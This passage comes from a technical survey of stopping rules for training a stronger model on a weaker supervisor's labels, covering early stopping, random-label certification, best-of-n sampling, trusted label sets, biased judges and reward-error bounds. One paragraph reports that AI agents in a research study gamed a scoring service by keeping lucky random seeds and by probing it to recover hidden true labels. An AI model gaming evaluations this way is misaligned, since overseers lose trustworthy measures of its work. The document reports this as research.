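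Forouzesh and Thiran also compared the two gradient rules on handwritten digits with 50% random labels. The lowest loss on new inputs at any point in training was 0.75. The rule of Mahsereci and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.86, gradient disparity at 1.08 and cross-validation at 1.09. Training without early stopping ended at 0.91, so by this measure gradient disparity was worse than not stopping at all. But loss and accuracy can move in different directions, and across a wider set of tests they found that gradient disparity beat cross-validation more consistently than the older rule did.

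Neither rule can separate a systematic error from a useful pattern. If long texts have wrong labels in every batch, a step that teaches the student to reverse its answers on long texts in one batch will also lower the loss on the next. The gradients therefore agree, and disparity stays low. The rule of Mahsereci and colleagues has the same weakness, because unlimited labels from the same supervisor would still contain the error. More labels can even make the student copy more of the error, because with four times as many, a gradient calculated from all of them has to shrink to half the size before training stops.

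### Adding random labels

A developer can also test directly how easily a student memorises. In *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), the developer adds extra inputs with random labels to the training data. If the student fits its normal labels but not the random ones, it has probably learned something general.

For yes-or-no questions, let e be the student's error on the normal training labels and r its error on the random ones. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the student's error on these should be close to e. Its error on the wrong half must then be about 2r − e, so it has fitted a share 1 − 2r + e of the wrong labels. Garg and colleagues assume that the student gives a wrong answer at least as often on inputs where it trained on that wrong answer as on new inputs. This gives

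true error ≤ e + 1 − 2r

plus a term for sampling error. If the student gets 5% of the normal labels and 45% of the random ones wrong, its true error is at most about 15%. If it has memorised every label, e and r are both zero and the limit is 100%, which is no use.

Garg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews, and added randomly labelled reviews equal to 20% of the normal data. Partway through training, their method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the true accuracy was 88.0%. The best accuracy without the random labels was 92.5%. The guarantee held in all their experiments, but it became useless when the student trained long enough to memorise the random labels. They present the method as a way to certify a model, though a developer could also use it to choose the checkpoint with the highest guaranteed accuracy.

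This guarantee requires the normal labels to be correct. If they come from an imperfect supervisor, the same calculation limits only how often the student disagrees with that supervisor on new inputs. A student that has learned all of the supervisor's systematic errors and ignores the random labels has e = 0 and r = 50%, the best possible result, even though it is no more accurate than the supervisor.

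*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* measures how much a single training step on a randomly labelled batch changes the loss on that batch, without adding the random labels to the training set. A large change means that the student memorises easily, which the paper calls susceptibility to noisy labels. Susceptibility correlated strongly with how many wrong labels a network had fitted. The method selects models with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. But when the training labels contain systematic errors, a student can only reach very high training accuracy by copying those errors.

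### When to stop sampling responses

In best-of-n sampling, the developer chooses how many responses to generate instead of how long to train. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing this number using only the reward model's scores. The rule applies to questions with a definite correct answer.

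Suppose the scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong responses have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n such scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best score at first usually belongs to a correct response. With enough samples, it will usually belong to a wrong one. The two highest scores are about equal when

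n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

The developer does not know which responses are correct, so the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for each question and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the correct responses. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 samples, the lower-scoring group varies more than the higher-scoring one, and the number of samples has reached the estimated n. The developer then uses the response with the highest score.

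Small errors in the estimates can greatly change the stopping point. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, a difference of 1.5 between the means gives 90 samples, and a difference of 2 gives almost 3,000.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a question and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with four reward models, using either a fixed number of samples or the rule with a maximum of 8,192. The last three columns cover only cases where more sampling eventually did harm, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true answers.

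| Reward model | All, 256 samples | All, 8,192 samples | All, rule | Harmful cases, 256 samples | Harmful cases, 8,192 samples | Harmful cases, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 35.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork 4B | 35.4 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.9 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork 8B | 36.4 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 16.2 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 8B | 33.0 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

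The rule generated 21–32% fewer samples than the full 8,192, with the same or slightly higher overall accuracy. In the harmful cases, it recovered only part of the loss, and taking 256 samples worked much better. Over all cases, though, taking 256 samples was two to three points less accurate than the rule.

The rule can also mislabel wrong responses as correct. Wrong responses had the higher average score in about 11% of cases. In most of these, the correct responses are mislabeled as wrong but vary less, so the rule never stops early. Early stopping could do harm only when the correct responses scored lower on average but varied more, which happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduces this to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%. These figures depend on reward models that usually score correct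 answers higher, and a reward model with a strong systematic error might not.

### Fixed budgets and tests with weak supervisors

A developer can also fix the number of training steps in advance. The supervisor's labels then can't influence when training stops, but useful warnings that appear during the run can't influence it either.

In Toner and Storkey's experiments, stopping on noisy labels beat the fixed budget in 75% of cases. The fixed budget did worst when the errors were random, because the long run let the network memorise them. But on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors, the fixed budget beat both forms of early stopping with all six loss functions. With one loss, it reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for stopping on true labels and 74.9% for stopping on noisy ones. Since even true labels did not help, the rule probably stopped training too early by waiting only ten epochs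 for an improvement. Toner and Storkey recommend waiting longer when few labels are wrong, because epoch-wise double descent can then produce a later, higher peak.

These comparisons used a single long training budget for each dataset, so they do not show how well a shorter one would have worked. A rough guess at the stopping time can be good enough when the range of good times is wide, as in the two-direction example, but it is riskier when the range is narrow or the developer does not know how quickly the student will learn the supervisor's errors.

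Only two of these approaches have been tried with language models trained on weaker models' labels. Burns and colleagues and EleutherAI used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. Fixed training budgets are also common. Burns and colleagues used one for reward modelling, and Shi and colleagues used one too, but neither group tested whether its budget worked better than a stopping rule.

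The evidence for the other rules comes from settings other than weak-to-strong training. Yuan and colleagues' only text experiment used a small three-layer network on news articles, and Forouzesh and Thiran used image networks. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, but its normal labels were correct. Some of the reward models in the best-of-n experiments were smaller than the language models they scored, but no student trained on those scores. A developer who applied any of these rules to weak-to-strong training would be relying on experiments whose label errors may be much harder to learn than a weaker language model's errors.

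## What extra information a stopping decision needs

A systematic error can make any of the rules in the previous section fail, and a better rule of the same kind would not fix this, because two situations can produce exactly the same training data and still require different stopping times. To tell them apart, a developer needs information that the supervisor's labels do not contain.

### Two worlds with the same labels

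The student described earlier first learns a task and then learns to treat long texts differently. Its supervisor could be right about texts of every length, or wrong about all the long ones. Training produces the same two checkpoints in both cases, because the inputs, the labels and the student are identical.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the supervisor's held-out labels | 66% | 90.5% |
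| True accuracy if the supervisor is right about long texts | 66% | 90.5% |
| True accuracy if the supervisor is wrong about long texts | 90% | 72.5% |

A rule that uses only the inputs, the labels and the student's behaviour sees the same data in both worlds, so it stops at the same point in both. Stopping at the earlier checkpoint loses 24.5 points of accuracy in the world where the supervisor is right about long texts, and continuing to the later one loses 17.5 points in the world where it is wrong. A developer who wants the highest expected accuracy should therefore stop early only if they think the supervisor is more than 58% likely to be wrong about long texts. They cannot get that probability from more of the same supervisor's labels.

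The same problem affects attempts to correct a biased judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied language models that compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. If answer i has quality θᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, the usual model makes the judge's preference for answer a over answer b depend on

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)

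where c is the judge's bias. Adding a constant δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves this expression unchanged. A biased judge and a fair judge of better elaborate answers can therefore make identical choices. On 48 sets of real judgements, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. The standard correction gives a definite answer only because it assumes that quality is unrelated to elaboration. In simulations, the correction helped when the correlation between them was low and did harm once it passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

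*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result for models applied to a new kind of data. No method of estimating their accuracy from unlabelled inputs works in every case without assumptions about how the data have changed.

Methods that rely on an assumption about the errors, such as stopping on noisy labels and the Label Wave rule of Yuan and colleagues, can still work well where the assumption holds. But the developer can't confirm the assumption from the supervisor's labels alone.

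### How a student could learn beyond its supervisor

Pretraining can make one of the two worlds more plausible, but a few labels can be enough to outweigh it. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a student gives 99% probability to its own way of answering long texts and 1% to the supervisor's way. If it treats each label as independent evidence that is 90% reliable, then by Bayes' rule each labelled long text multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor's way by nine. After three labels, the student favours the supervisor's way by about seven to one.

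The labels are not separate pieces of evidence if one systematic error could have produced them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supervisor would make this particular error. The odds that the student is right are then

0.99 × 0.05 : 0.01 × 0.95

or about 5 to 1. They are the same after ten long texts as after ten million, because both explanations predict the same labels. A student that reasoned this way could keep learning from its supervisor without eventually copying the error.

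Ordinary training doesn't limit the total influence of the labels, so enough of them can override almost any prior knowledge. Early stopping and regularization roughly limit that influence, but they limit it for correct labels too. The right limit depends on how likely the supervisor is to make the error. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the supervisor's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and below 1% the student should accept it.

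### A small set of trusted labels

The most direct extra information is a set of true labels that the developer uses only to compare checkpoints. Its size depends on Δ, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints, and on d, the share of questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the number of questions must be

n = 4(d − Δ²) / Δ²

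If two checkpoints differ in accuracy by two percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions, the more accurate checkpoint will score higher about 98% of the time on a test of about 1,000 questions. On a test of 250 questions, it will score higher about 84% of the time.

For yes-or-no questions, the developer can avoid most of the labeling when comparing two checkpoints. If the checkpoints give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the questions on which they disagree need a trusted label.

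| Difference in accuracy | Exactly one checkpoint right | Questions needed | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 4,000 | 400 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 points | 10% | 156 | 16 |
| 17.5 points (the text-length example) | 24.5% | 28 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the checkpoints disagree only as much as their accuracies require, and the formula is approximate for such small numbers. Still, a few dozen trusted labels could reveal a large copied error, while finding the exact peak of a nearly flat accuracy curve could take thousands.

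Experiments also suggest that a small set of true labels can be enough. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on eight datasets with labels from imperfect sources such as keyword rules. Using labels from the same sources to choose the stopping point and other settings worked no better than choosing settings at random. About 30 true labels per class usually gave most of the benefit of a much larger trusted set.

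True labels were often more useful for training than for choosing settings. With 10 to 20 true labels per class, a model trained only on them usually beat one of the best methods for learning from weak labels, which used the true labels only to choose its settings. Training on the weak labels first and then on the true ones did about as well as the more complicated methods, even with five true labels per class. A developer with a trusted set of labels should therefore compare both uses. The results could be different for a supervisor much better than a keyword rule.

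Xu and colleagues used trusted labels for a narrower decision, whether to correct a judge for one suspected bias. With at least ten trusted items, their test led to no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, although the true rate of harmful corrections could still be as high as about 6%.

Mixing in cheap labels from the supervisor does not save much. A common method averages the supervisor's scores over many questions and then corrects the average using the few questions that also have true labels. With unlimited cheap labels, this is worth multiplying the number of true labels by

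1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the supervisor's scores and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this factor is at most 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. A student that has overtaken its supervisor is in that position. Their result concerns the accuracy of one model, so the saving for a comparison between two checkpoints could be different.

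They also proved that scoring students against uncorrected labels can reverse their ranking. Suppose an 80% accurate supervisor scores two students on yes-or-no questions, and both students are right wherever the supervisor is right. A 90% accurate student agrees with the supervisor on 90% of questions, but a 95% accurate student agrees on only 85%, so the better student gets the lower score.

A trusted set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents develop methods for training on weak labels and let them submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true label from the change in score. Limiting submissions stopped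 this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. A developer who compares hundreds of checkpoints on the same few questions could overfit to them without meaning to, so the final check needs a separate trusted set.

A trusted set is practical when experts can find the right answers given enough time, even if they could not label the whole training set. Occasional random mistakes by the experts are tolerable, but they increase the number of questions needed. If the experts get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, the set needs about 1,560 questions instead of 1,000. If they share the supervisor's systematic errors, their labels will favour the wrong checkpoint, however many they provide.

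### A known limit on the reward's error

When optimising a student against a reward, a developer can use a limit on how wrong the reward could be in place of trusted labels. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from such a limit. The paper describes a student's behaviour by a list of numbers, η, which records how often the student takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The reward is another list, with one value for each action in each situation. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the student's total reward.

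Both lists are directions or positions in the same space, so the error in the proxy reward can be expressed as an angle. (The calculation ignores parts of the reward that cannot affect which behaviour is best.) If the true reward lies at most an angle θ from the proxy, training should stop when

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < ‖R‖ sin θ

where ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward.

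The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is largest when the student moves straight in the direction of the proxy. As the student reaches the limits of what is possible in its environment, it has to turn, and the gain shrinks. Suppose the true reward can lie up to θ = 30° from the proxy. The rule then stops training when the gain falls below sin θ, or 50%, of its maximum. A step at 70° to the proxy achieves only 34% of the maximum. It would also lower a true reward that lies 30° from the proxy on the far side, because that reward is at 100° to the step. The rule stops training before any true reward within the 30° limit can fall.

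Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. In most runs, the true reward would not have fallen even without stopping, but the rule cannot identify those runs. It suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than the best average result.

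The guarantee depends on θ, and if the true angle is larger than the developer's limit, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the reward model was trained or from expert judgements of the true reward. Expert judgements don't help if people cannot assess the student's work, and a limit based on the training data would have to allow for errors shared by everyone who supplied the data. For language models, η would also be an enormous list that the developer could only estimate from samples.

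### Supervisors with independent errors

Several supervisors can provide information that one cannot, provided that their errors are independent. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used this to estimate accuracy from predictions alone. In the simplest case, three models answer yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, and each model is equally accurate on both kinds. Let bᵢ be twice model i's accuracy minus 1. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the answers of models i and j is

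cᵢⱼ = bᵢbⱼ

so

b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, correlations of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.20 give b₁ = 0.6, or an accuracy of 80%. The developer only has to assume that the models are better than chance.

To choose a stopping time, the developer could estimate each checkpoint's accuracy from the correlations among that checkpoint and two models that played no part in its training. Errors that the student shares with those models would inflate the estimate. If a later checkpoint was only 75% accurate but shared enough mistakes with the other models to raise its correlations with them to 0.30 and 0.36, its estimated accuracy would be about 87%.

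Language models share many errors, and Goel and colleagues also found more overlap among more capable models, so the assumption of independence may be weakest for the models that people find hardest to check. Shared errors also weaken majority voting. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a jury of language-model judges failed to improve reliability, which the paper attributes to shared errors. In the paper's formula, nine independent judges who are each 75% accurate would reach about 95% by majority vote. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, they would reach 84%, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 87.5%.

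Logical rules about the answers are another source of information. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used rules such as that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes. If two classifiers' answers break such a rule, at least one answer is wrong. On four datasets, the method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points without labels. This can work when nobody can check individual answers, if people know how the answers must fit together. It would miss mistakes that are consistent with each other.

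### Stopping times from tasks with known answers

A developer could find the best stopping time on a similar task with true labels, but that time can be wrong for the real task if the student learns the two at different speeds. In the linear theory's two-direction example, the best time was about t = 7. If both eigenvalues were ten times smaller, the best time would be about 70, and stopping at 7 would leave a squared error of 0.30, three times the supervisor's. The developer could correct for an overall difference in speed by watching how quickly the student fits its labels, but the best time also depends on the target and the supervisor's errors, which are harder to observe.

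The results of Wen and colleagues are a useful test of transfer, although they concern whole training methods rather than stopping times alone. Their agents worked on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on checking mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both tasks, and the other worked only on mathematics. Because the researchers allowed new settings for each task, even the successful transfer was easier than reusing a fixed stopping time.

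A leading method improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise, when researchers tried it with production data on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The researchers think they may have failed to draw out what the larger model knew. A method can therefore do very well on a task with known answers but bring little benefit elsewhere, even when the general idea is sound.

People might be able to check the easy questions in a subject but not the hard ones. A stopping time chosen using the easy questions would then be reasonable for the hard ones only if the student learned the supervisor's errors about equally quickly on both. The developer cannot test this directly.

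### Feedback from outside the training process

Outside feedback means scoring the student during training with something other than the supervisor or reward model. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for platforms that run many fine-tuning jobs. The platform regularly scores each student on a separate evaluation, stops a reinforcement-learning job when the score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

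Every job in the tests was simulated. In the main test, 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of these, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, and in the rest it kept rising. Precision is the share of stopped jobs whose score declined, and recall is the share of jobs with declining scores that the rule stopped.

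| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 65% of planned training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| EvalStop with the noisiest scores | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The false-alarm rates seem to include healthy fine-tuning jobs that didn't use reinforcement learning, because the fixed rule stopped every reinforcement-learning job and its rate is still only 64.5%. Counting only healthy reinforcement-learning jobs would raise EvalStop's rate from 1.5% to a little over 2%.

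The simulation's design largely determines how the evaluation score compares with training loss. The loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy and declining jobs, so it could not be used to tell them apart, while the evaluation score was the true quality plus random noise. The results show that two falls in a row in the evaluation score are a good sign of a decline when the score is reliable, but not that a developer will have a reliable score. Zhang and colleagues name tests on real training runs as the main missing step.

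Another model would probably evaluate work that people cannot check. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one, and gives no credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. If a student becomes more accurate than its judge, further improvement could look like a decline, and EvalStop would end training too soon. Some tasks avoid this problem because they provide feedback that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a prediction comes true.

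*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a stopping rule that looks similar but uses no outside feedback. The method alternates between training a student with a reward model and updating the reward model on the student's old and new responses. In each round, the current reward model compares the new student's responses with the previous student's on 2,000 prompts. If the new student wins less than 60% of the time, the method stops and keeps the previous student.

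To test the threshold, they trained a student for four rounds and also evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses.

| Round | Win rate according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The rule stopped training in the fourth round, when the benchmark result fell, but the reward model still rated the new student above the old one, so it got the direction of the change wrong. The rule worked because the apparent improvement had shrunk, and a threshold of 55% would have let training continue. This evidence comes from one run with one threshold, which the researchers based on the first round's win rate. If a student learned a flaw that the reward model strongly overrates, its win rate could rise and the rule would not stop training.

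### Changes that should not affect the answer

A developer may know that two inputs have the same right answer without knowing what that answer is. Xu and colleagues used this to separate quality from bias. They presented the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so any preference between them had to come from the judge's bias. This gave the comparisons strong evidence about c, which they had previously lacked entirely.

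The same idea could help with a stopping decision. In the text-length example, a developer could add irrelevant sentences to short texts and count how often the student's answer changed. The earlier checkpoint is 90% accurate on both short and long texts, while the later one is 95% accurate on short texts and 20% accurate on long ones. If both treated the padded texts like other long ones, at most 20% of the earlier checkpoint's answers would change, compared with at least 75% of the later one's. A sharp rise in changed answers during training would be a reason to stop, and the developer could measure it without labeling any texts.

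Wen and colleagues' agents found a related check useful in training. The check is whether a student still prefers the same reply when the two replies appear in the opposite order. A method that combined several other techniques with a reward for confident answers that passed this check reached a PGR of 0.93, although the agents developed it using scores based on true labels.

These checks can still work when people cannot judge the answers, but each one tests only for an error the developer has thought of. A student that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a text will pass.
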